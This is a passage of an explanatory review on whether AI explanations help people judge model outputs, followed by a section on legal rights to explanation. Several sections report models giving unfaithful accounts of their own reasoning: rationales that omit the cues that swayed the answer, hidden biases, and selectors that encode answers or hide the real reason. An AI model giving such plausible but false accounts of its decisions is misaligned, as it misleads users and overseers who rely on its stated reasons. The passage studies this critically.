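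A rise in trust or acceptance is therefore not a success in itself. An explanation that makes people accept every output raises both without helping anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers need to know how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that even the rate of accepting wrong outputs can mislead, because people sometimes make the same mistake as the model on their own. One remedy is to have people decide alone first and then count how often they change their minds.

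Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. A patient can have extrinsic trust in a doctor because she has a long record of correct diagnoses, or intrinsic trust because she cites respectable studies for her claims. Intrinsic trust in a model requires a faithful explanation that lets a person understand how the model decides, and this must match her idea of how it should decide. Someone with no idea what a diagnosis should be based on can't gain intrinsic trust in a diagnostic model, however simple it is.

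Jacovi and colleagues also assume that a model becomes more trustworthy when it decides the way people think it should. The experiments on training with rationales offer little support for this assumption if the contract is to give correct answers on new cases.

### More acceptance, right or wrong

When an AI system is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation that simply persuades them to follow the system will look useful. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI system that gave explanations. But the system alone was right 87% of the time, so leaving people out would have produced the best results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in every earlier study it compared for which exact figures were available.

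They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI system did about equally well: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Their studies had 1,626 participants, with about 100 in each condition of the final experiment. Some participants saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

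On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the system's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its answer. On all three tasks, people working with the system did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

This average combines opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer improved people's decisions when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people did about 5% better with such explanations when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the system's mistakes on books, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

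In a more recent experiment with a much stronger model, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 12 of the 16. Half of the participants saw a short written explanation. Separately, half saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

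| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Photo and specification assessments as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

With explanations, people accepted more right advice. How much wrong advice they rejected changed only slightly, and chance could easily explain the change (p = .515). Each person saw only four wrong recommendations, though, so the study could have missed a real effect on the rejection of errors. Mishra and colleagues tested whether explanations affected acceptance differently for right and wrong advice and found no significant difference, so the study doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

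People still made slightly better decisions with explanations, largely because the model was usually right. Its advice was right in 75% of cases and wrong in 25%, so accuracy rose by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 percentage points. The effect with another model would depend on how often that model is right. The separate assessments are a clearer example because they significantly reduced the rejection of wrong advice, by 6.1 points, while raising the acceptance of right advice by 4.9. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right less than about 55% of the time, the assessments would make their decisions worse.

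That reduction seems to have happened because people treated agreement between GPT-5.1's two assessments as confirmation, although both came from the same model. By design, GPT-5.1 was equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not. Yet when people could see that the assessments agreed, they rejected only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't. Seeing that the assessments disagreed made no difference to what people did.

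Even the participants who saw both explanations and separate assessments made the right decision only 66.9% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

### When people can't judge the answer themselves

The car buyers could look at the photographs and form their own opinion, but people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't judge the answer for themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems.

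Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. For the one-sided version, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even if it wasn't.

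| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

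Palod and colleagues call the share in the last column false trust. It differs from the share of wrong answers that people accepted, but one can be worked out from the other. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, and 47.3% of those were wrong. That is 27.1% of all answers. Since half of all answers were wrong, people accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. (The precision and recall figures in the same paper imply slightly different rates, of about 53% with the answer only and 55% with traces.)

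Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because people who see them accept more answers, whether right or wrong. This is partly true of one-sided arguments, but acceptance rose more for right answers (about 14 points) than for wrong ones (4 points).

The conclusion doesn't fit the results for traces. People who saw them accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. Their judgements were correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% without an explanation, and were as accurate as with arguments for and against. False trust was also highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations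 gave them useful information.

Participants said that the trace helped them understand how the model had reached its answer in only 56.5% of cases. The reported percentages imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace helpful and 56% when they didn't. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, although a difference of this size could be chance. People said that one-sided arguments helped them in 83% of cases, but the answers were wrong about equally often whether they said so or not. This is to be expected, because DeepSeek V3 was instructed to write those arguments. It also wrote them after R1 had answered, so they couldn't show how R1 had reached its answer.

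### Arguments for and against

People accepted wrong answers least often, 46.9% of the time, when they saw arguments on both sides. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with medical advice, such arguments would be a better choice than traces, which led to the same overall accuracy. Palod and colleagues' figures show that people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with either arguments on both sides or summaries than with no explanation, though the improvement was smaller with summaries. The paper says this happened only with arguments on both sides.

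These results are suggestive at best. With about 100 wrong answers in each condition, the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven answers, which could easily be chance. The rise in right answers accepted when participants saw traces is larger, but it is less certain than it looks because each participant's judgements are related.

The arguments against an answer can also have little substance. In the paper's example, R1 solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer consisted mostly of mistakes that someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying an actual error. Some readers may notice this and conclude that the answer is right, but others may start to doubt it for no reason. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, 80% of judgements were correct without an explanation and only 61.5% with arguments on both sides. Few participants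 knew the answers to such problems, so this difference may not mean much either.

Bansal and colleagues had tried a simpler form of the same idea, highlighting the words that supported both the positive and the negative reading of a review. In a pilot study this reduced overreliance, but people also did worse when the system was right. They then tried highlighting both sides only when the system's confidence was low. People followed its advice less often in those cases, as intended, but doubting a recommendation helps only if people can then find the right answer themselves, and their decisions weren't significantly better overall.

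### Something to check

A person who doubts an answer needs a way to check it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers to general-knowledge questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues expect that broken links or worthless sources wouldn't have this benefit. Someone also has to open the links for them to help. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented.

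People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Language models can contradict themselves within a single response. Training a model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate might therefore remove one of the few signs of error that people can use.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) let people look up the evidence behind an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. The researchers varied the type of explanation, how certain the system was and whether its verdict was correct. In all conditions, people used the evidence to check the verdict. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. They also tried to work out how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had removed the sources' names.

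It seems reasonable to use an explanation to decide whether to read the evidence, as long as wrong verdicts come with explanations that look wrong. If an explanation is convincing but false, a reader who does this will skip the evidence when she needs it most.

The difference between explaining a decision and supporting it with evidence may account for some of the conflicting results. Mishra and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are useful mainly when they let people verify the answer. GPT-5.1 explained how it had judged a price but gave no new information about the car. But a reader can check some steps of a mathematical derivation even if she couldn't have found them herself, which may be why traces seem to have helped with the exam problems.

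### What reviews have found

Mishra and colleagues cite two reviews of research that isn't limited to text. The first, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), found that people make better decisions with an AI system's predictions, but that adding explanations gives no further improvement on average. The second covered 106 experiments and found that people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Explanations may still help in some cases, but developers can't assume that they will.

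The evidence for language tasks is thinner than the number of datasets suggests. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examined 53 English datasets used to study explanations. They looked for tasks with a real application, realistic inputs, enough difficulty that a person would want help, and serious consequences for errors. Only four met all these conditions and had no quality problems. Common-sense questions, such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal, did not qualify because people don't need a model to answer them.

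They then ran a study with one of the four, in which people checked legal claims against non-disclosure agreements, a form of natural language inference with practical consequences. Participants made a first decision before seeing the explanation, and could choose to see the model's prediction while making it. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on this step so that they wouldn't just click through. Neither highlighted passages nor influential training examples improved their decisions beyond what they achieved with the model's prediction and confidence.

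Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also studied a setup in which a second model passes on only the cases that the first would probably get wrong. To the researchers' surprise, the explanations in these cases pointed to the correct evidence, rather than to irrelevant passages that would have alerted the reader. This is a problem for the idea that people can catch errors by checking whether a model used the evidence they expect. A model can find the right clause in a contract and still misread it, and a reader who sees the right clause highlighted may be reassured.

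Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines utility as whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. The contract study shows why this distinction is necessary, since a highlight can mark the right evidence and still be useless for deciding whether the model's conclusion is correct.

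### Has anyone tested the match itself?

Most of these experiments don't test the 2021 proposal directly, because they don't vary how well an explanation matches people's expectations. Mishra and colleagues varied whether people saw an explanation. Palod and colleagues and Warren and colleagues compared different types of explanation, while Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues compared highlights and training examples with no explanation. Kim and colleagues varied whether explanations and sources were present and looked at inconsistencies. The results show how explanations affect people's decisions, but not whether people decide better when the reasons are the ones they expect.

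Two studies came closer. Bansal and colleagues replaced the system's highlights on the reviews with phrases that one of the researchers had chosen as convincing. These should match readers' expectations better than the output of an attribution method. Of the participants who saw these phrases on the beer reviews, 70% found the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But they did not make significantly better decisions than participants who saw the system's own highlights.

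Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, instead made some of the explanations worse. They showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative. They highlighted the five words with the highest gradients in five of the reviews and random words in the other five. They then asked whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the model's label.

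On average, people said yes for 4.02 of the five reviews with real highlights and for 2.59 of the five with random ones. They noticed a poor match, but still saw random words as support in about half the cases. The study doesn't show whether they would have accepted wrong predictions, because Rahimi and Jain assumed that all ten were correct. They also used different reviews for the real and the random highlights, which may explain some of the difference.

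In both studies, the researchers changed the explanation but not the model, whereas the proposal concerns what the model relies on. A direct test would need two models that are equally accurate on familiar cases, only one of which relies on the expected evidence. Bang and colleagues' digit classifiers come close, since one recognised shapes and the other relied mainly on a coloured square. Participants would see faithful explanations of both models while the colours still matched the digits, then decide which outputs to accept once the colours were random. If the explanations led them to reject the colour model's new mistakes but still accept the shape model's correct answers, their trust would be warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. The experiment would be harder to build with text, because a model that misuses word order can rely on exactly the words people expect.

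## Can an explanation look right and still be false?

Developers can reward a model for giving explanations that resemble human rationales. The reward will rise if the model starts to rely on the evidence people expect, but it will also rise if only the explanations change. Ferreira and colleagues found that training can make a model's attention look much more human while the model keeps relying on the same words.

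Some systems seem to rule this out by design. In the two-part systems that DeYoung and colleagues tested, a selector picks words from a text and a predictor labels the text from those words alone:

m(x) = mₚ(mₛ(x) ⊙ x)

Here x is the text and mₛ is the selector, which gives each word a 1 or a 0. The ⊙ operation blanks out every word with a 0. Because the predictor, mₚ, receives only the remaining words, researchers generally accept these highlights as faithful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a highlight can be faithful in this sense and still mislead the people who read it.

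### Answers hidden in the highlights

The selector reads the whole text and may determine a label before it picks any words. It could then highlight words near the beginning of every positive review and near the end of every negative one, so the predictor could get the label from the position of the highlighted words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation because it carries information in a form its readers would not expect.

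To see whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decisions from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for a 2016 system whose two parts learn together, and 54% for FRESH, a system whose parts learn separately (chance is 50%). On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 35 to 42% of the time (chance is 25%). They say the results show only that the predictor isn't guaranteed to ignore the positions, not that it uses them.

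A selector that encodes no hidden message might also leave a pattern. If disappointed reviewers tend to save their verdict for the last line, highlights in negative reviews will cluster there. Another of their tests makes a better comparison, between the highlighted text and the full text. They counted commas, dashes, capital letters and a few similar features in each, and tried to guess the decision from the counts. The guesses were more accurate with the highlighted text for every system they could test, but only by about 1 to 7 percentage points.

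In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector and a predictor together on handwritten digits, and let the selector pass only one pixel of each image to the predictor. The system still got 96% of the digits right. One pixel can't show which digit somebody wrote, so the selector must have recognised the digit and signalled it by its choice of pixel. To detect this, Jethani and colleagues propose training another model to classify inputs from randomly chosen parts, so that it can't learn the selector's code. If this model fails on the selector's choices while the original predictor succeeds, the choices themselves encoded the answer.

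A lone highlighted pixel or comma would look absurd to a human reader. Requiring highlights to look like human ones would therefore get rid of many Trojan explanations, but it would not solve the worse problem of explanations that look right and are still false.

### "Iran" and "disappointed"

Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a selector has learned to imitate human rationales, and "Iran" predicts a negative review better than "disappointed" does in the training data, since people also write "not disappointed". The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran". But human annotators would be unlikely to cite a country's name as their reason, so the selector passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer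 to "positive".

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector, because the selector in effect makes the decision and the predictor follows it. "Disappointed" is a good clue for the predictor only because the selector passes it on after deciding on "negative". The highlight would get a perfect score for similarity to a human rationale. Training on human rationales made the explanation more misleading here, because the selector learned which evidence to leave out.

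*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how to deliberately build a system whose explanations look right but are false. An ordinary classifier reads the full text and decides. A selector then picks the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the decision, and a predictor learns to reproduce the decision from them. A single network then learns to imitate the classifier and selector together, leaving no separate classifier to find. The finished system highlights sensible words and has the same structure as one that really does base its decision on the words it highlights.

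Both examples are artificial, and neither paper shows how often ordinary training produces a dominant selector. Zheng and colleagues do show that one would be hard to notice. They made small changes to film reviews that kept the meaning, such as "story" to "narrative", and looked only at cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. The highlights still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. For the less stable model, most of these changes affected words other than the replaced one. They also showed ten examples of a model's highlights to graduate students who knew machine learning, and asked them to match the highlights to the original and reworded sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give.

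A selector can also mislead by leaving out the evidence that made other evidence relevant. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths among patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the best guide if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better if it is normal. A selector can read the troponin value, pass on whichever image applies and leave the value out. The doctor then sees a highlighted heart scan, as she would expect for a heart patient, but never learns that the blood test determined which image was relevant. Jethani and colleagues prove that penalising longer selections in training favours leaving out such values.

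### What people take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg explain these failures with two ideas from social science. Causal attribution means identifying the events that led to a decision, and social attribution means ascribing an intention or belief to whoever made it. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" makes both kinds of attribution. People also attribute intentions and beliefs to machines. If a translation system always makes "doctor" masculine, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men.

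The causal account in the Iran example is true, since the predictor received only "disappointed". But readers also assume that the selector picked out the important parts of the review without first deciding the verdict, and that the predictor then weighed them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want an explanation to be faithful and also to have been produced the way readers assume. They call such explanations aligned with human expectations, meaning expectations about how to read the explanation, so a model that marks down cheap freelancers for no good reason could still come with an explanation that nobody misreads.

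People can reasonably take a highlight as a summary that someone made before deciding, or as evidence that someone picked afterwards to support the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder. Two imaginary systems both answer "positive", but one highlights only the word "nice" and the other highlights the main good and bad points. "Nice" is easier to understand, but a selector that picks it has obviously decided already. That highlight wouldn't help a customer who wanted to know whether the holder's sturdiness had affected the answer.

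Some researchers reject the idea that making explanations resemble human rationales would fix the problem. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, but a model that learns to sound plausible is learning to persuade her that the decision is right. When the decision is wrong, these researchers argue, a plausible explanation turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie.

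Their remedy changes the order of events so that the highlight really is evidence. The predictor first reads the full text and decides. A selector then looks for words that, on their own, lead the same predictor to the same answer. A reader who takes the highlight as support for the decision is then right, because the system has checked it.

They also recommend asking why the model chose one label over another. In one of their examples, BERT labelled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. It chose the right label when given only the body of the article, but adding just "Siemens" or "Users" from the headline brought back the mistake. A developer could start debugging from those words.

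The remedy makes a highlight true by reducing what it is meant to show. If the new system answers "negative" because of "Iran" but would also answer "negative" from "disappointed" alone, "disappointed" passes the check. The word does support the decision, but a reader who wanted to know why the model made it still won't learn about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that their highlights don't cover everything the predictor considered. Zheng and colleagues also raise the familiar objection to tests on damaged text. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by including randomly highlighted texts in the predictor's training.

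### Models that explain themselves

A self-explanation doesn't offer even the limited guarantee that a highlight does, because a language model can use evidence it doesn't mention. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this early on in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues in the prompt, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always (A). The cues swayed the models towards particular answers, and the models wrote reasoning that supported those answers but systematically failed to mention the cues.

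Mayne and colleagues, who measured how well explanations help an observer predict a model's behavior, argue that tests with planted misleading cues become less informative as models improve, because the cues no longer mislead stronger models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) instead tests models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It counts an applicant characteristic as a hidden bias if it has a statistically significant effect on the decisions but the models' reasoning doesn't mention it. The paper found such biases in the hiring task without planting a misleading cue.

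Neither approach shows whether explanations that look more human are also more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measured both qualities in the same explanations. It tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on two ERASER tasks, film reviews and natural language inference. Each model labelled a text, then had to edit it as little as possible so that its own label would change, and finally labelled the edited text.

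In one of their examples, the review is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The model changes "dull" to "engaging", "predictable" to "enjoyable" and "failed" to "managed". If it now answers "positive", the edit has worked. The flip rate is the share of edits that work:

Flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

f is the model's label, xᵢ is the original text, x′ᵢ is the edited one, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels differ. Kalyvas and colleagues measure faithfulness this way. They measure likeness to human rationales by the share of a model's edits that fall on words annotators had marked. If an annotator had marked only "dull" and "predictable", that share would be 2/3 in this example.

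Both scores rose steeply with size. These are averages over three ways of asking for the edit:

| Smallest to largest model | Flip rate | Edits on human-marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, film reviews | 4.2% → 89.3% | 33.4% → 50.0% |
| Qwen, film reviews | 12.4% → 87.3% | 29.8% → 58.5% |
| Llama, inference | 19.8% → 88.5% | 25.7% → 50.5% |
| Qwen, inference | 51.4% → 93.6% | 34.1% → 49.8% |

Across all settings, both the flip rate and the overlap with human rationales rose with model size (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.78). For each doubling in size, the flip rate was about 12 percentage points higher and the overlap about 3 points higher. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions, and that this evidence is closer to the evidence people use.

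If both scores rise with size, they will also rise together across models. That doesn't tell us whether a more human-like explanation from a given model is more likely to be faithful. For that, it helps to compare the three prompts. The plain prompt simply asks for an edit that changes the label. Another asks in the same conversation in which the model gave its label. The rationale-guided prompt has the model first list the words that caused its label and then change only words from that list. Averaging the paper's results over models and tasks gives:

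| Prompt | Flip rate | Edits on human-marked words | Flip rate, Qwen 14B and larger | Edits on human-marked words, Qwen 14B and larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Same conversation | 65% | 43% | 91% | 48% |
| Rationale-guided | 63% | 46% | 84% | 53% |

Kalyvas and colleagues write that the rationale-guided prompt makes explanations more human-like but less faithful. The average flip rate was slightly lower than with the same-conversation prompt, but no lower than with the plain prompt. The three largest Qwen models fit the claim better, since their flip rates fell on both tasks. The largest Llama model doesn't fit it, because both of its scores rose on film reviews. Overall, the prompt clearly made explanations look more human, but it didn't reliably make them more faithful.

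Picking a prompt by likeness can therefore lead to a worse choice. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, the rationale-guided prompt raised the overlap from 42.5% to 60.2%, but the share of edits that failed to change the label more than doubled, from 8.0% to 17.6%. This is perhaps partly because the model could change only the words on its list. A smaller edit can target the right words and still fail to change the label.

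A high flip rate is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it sounds. An earlier paper, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on simple cases with two to four features, such as a house's floor area and number of bedrooms. The researchers ran the models on every possible combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each answer. When they asked OpenAI's o3 what would make it value a house at over $1.5 million, its suggestions always raised the valuation above that amount. But 46% of the time it proposed the biggest house available, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, which reveals almost nothing about what decided its original valuation.

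When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the task of predicting a person's income, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

The edits in the Kalyvas study were less crude than the mansion example and stayed fairly close to the original texts. But changing "dull" to "engaging" would probably alter the answer of any competent sentiment classifier. Larger models may have higher flip rates because they are better at interpreting film reviews, which requires no special self-knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues could have checked this by testing whether one model's edits changed another model's label equally often, but they did not. An edit that fails to change the label is more informative, because it shows that the model wrongly predicted its own behaviour.

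### Can a plausible explanation be useful anyway?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to whether people can act on self-explanations. A language model could translate attribution scores into plain language for people who can't read them. It could give a doctor the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and let her decide. Several models could argue different sides of a question. Herrewijnen and colleagues would judge these uses by whether people make better decisions and know when to override the model or ask for help.

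An explanation can be useful for the facts it gives about a patient or a candidate. If Gemini comments that a freelancer's rate is below the offer, a recruiter can check this against the profile. If the comment is true and relevant, it is useful to her however Gemini arrived at its score. But the profile can't show whether the low rate was the reason for the score. In the 63 cases where Karvonen and Marks changed a hiring decision by changing the signals of race or gender, everything the model wrote about the candidate's qualifications could have been accurate.

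A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what drove the decision, as does a developer looking for a fault. Herrewijnen and colleagues include audits and appeals among the uses of self-explanations, and for these a good argument isn't enough. They warn against acting on unfaithful explanations, but they also suggest that the value of an argument doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. These positions are compatible only if users know whether they are getting an argument for the conclusion or an account of how the model reached it.

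Checking an argument also takes expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may convince a patient while a doctor sees the flaw in the reasoning. Models readily give arguments for wrong answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, found that when a judge's verdict disagreed with human labels, its rationale supported the wrong verdict in 65.8% of cases. A reader who checks only whether the reasons fit the conclusion would miss these errors.

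### What a likeness score is worth

Suppose a screener writes 100 explanations, and 90 of them give the reasons recruiters would give, so its likeness score is 90%. If tests have shown that 95 of the 100 are faithful, then at least 85 are both faithful and human-like (90 + 95 − 100), and in those cases the screener relied on the evidence recruiters expect. With the same likeness score, that number could be as low as 50 if only 60 are faithful, and it could be zero if nobody has tested for faithfulness.

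Faithful explanations are valuable even when they don't look human, because they show developers what to investigate, as with Amazon's hiring tool. A strange explanation that isn't faithful may just be a poor description of a sound decision.

Making an unfaithful explanation look more human can do harm. Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people fill the gaps in an explanation with their own understanding of the world. If the explanation is wrong about the model, people who accept it come away with a false picture of how the model works, while sceptics learn nothing but aren't misled. An odd explanation gives people a reason to be sceptical, and rewriting it to match a human rationale removes that reason.

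Wang proposes a useful standard for language models that explain human choices: the evidence should rule out weaker alternatives, such as a system that predicts a choice and then attaches a convincing reason. If we apply this standard to models that explain themselves, an explanation's likeness to a human one is not evidence that it is faithful. A system could base its answer on the word "Iran", show "disappointed" as its reason, and still get a perfect score for likeness. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reveal which word the system actually used.

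However, such a swap tests one suspicion at a time, and no test settles faithfulness in general. Sun notes that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. The conclusions vary between tasks and models. An employer who reports that a screener's explanations match those its recruiters give should therefore also report which faithfulness test the explanations passed, and whether that test used the same model, prompt and kind of application.

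## Do a model's stated reasons give overseers what they need?

A rejected applicant has only the reasons someone gives her, because she can't change words in her application and run the screener again. The recruiter who supervises the screener and the regulator who inspects it can find out more, but they also depend partly on stated reasons. The law sets minimum standards for what each of them must receive.

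### The right to an explanation

The leading European case on what an applicant can demand is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. CK asked how the assessment worked. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information made her credit look very good, the opposite of what the profiling had found.

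The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it, so they must be able to understand the reasons. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation.

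"Actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful, and "intelligible" means that the reader must be able to understand it. The CJEU did not require the reasons to be ones CK would have expected. If the agency had scored people by their house numbers, it could have met its duty to explain by saying so clearly and truthfully, although CK could then have challenged the method. The GDPR places a narrower restriction on the evidence itself, allowing decisions of this kind to use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, only under strict conditions.

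The rule covers Dun & Bradstreet even though it only supplied a score and the phone operator refused the contract. The CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Workday's answer that employers make the final decision might therefore be weaker in Europe if employers followed its rankings closely, though the 2023 case was about credit.

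The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Someone who believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A recital to the Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC likewise insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must be able to challenge decisions effectively.

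This right may add less than it seems to. It applies only where no other EU law grants it, and a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that it remains secondary to the GDPR. Its coverage also has a gap. A recruiter who rejects a candidate after seeing a low score may truthfully describe the main elements of her own decision and mention that the screener ranked the candidate, without anyone finding out why the score was low.

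In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the lender to disclose the factors that actually led to the refusal, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

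The GDPR and Regulation B require the reasons to be true, but not to match what people expect. Article 86 requires them to be clear and meaningful. All three leave it to the applicant to object if she learns that a decision rested on evidence she thinks irrelevant.

### One refused application

Suppose that an agency scores phone customers on three factors, gives each factor equal weight, and requires an average of 50 points. It refuses an applicant on these grounds:

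| Factor | Data used | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 80 |
| Neighbourhood | Her former address | 10 |
| Time at address | One year | 45 |
| Average | | 45 |

If the agency tells her only that it weighted socio-demographic data equally, as Dun & Bradstreet told CK, she has nothing to contest. With the table, she can see that the agency used her old address. If her present neighbourhood is worth 40 points, her average rises to 55 and she gets the contract. She can make this objection without understanding credit scoring or having a view on which factors should count.

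If the address is correct, she can argue that her neighbourhood is no evidence of whether she will pay €10 a month. Expectations do matter here, in the sense of what the agency ought to rely on. The GDPR entitles her to put this argument to a human being, but it doesn't guarantee that she will win. If one of the factors were her sex, she might also have a discrimination claim. Sex could plausibly be a factor, since an expert appointed by the Austrian court listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind CK's score.

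Her remaining option is to dispute the explanation itself. The table might be false, as the information CK received seems to have been. The Austrian court feared that the right to information would be useless if a company could give wrong information. Its expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet hand over the formula, the values it had assigned to CK, and the scores the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers. If somebody with the same data had got 70 points, CK would know the explanation was wrong.

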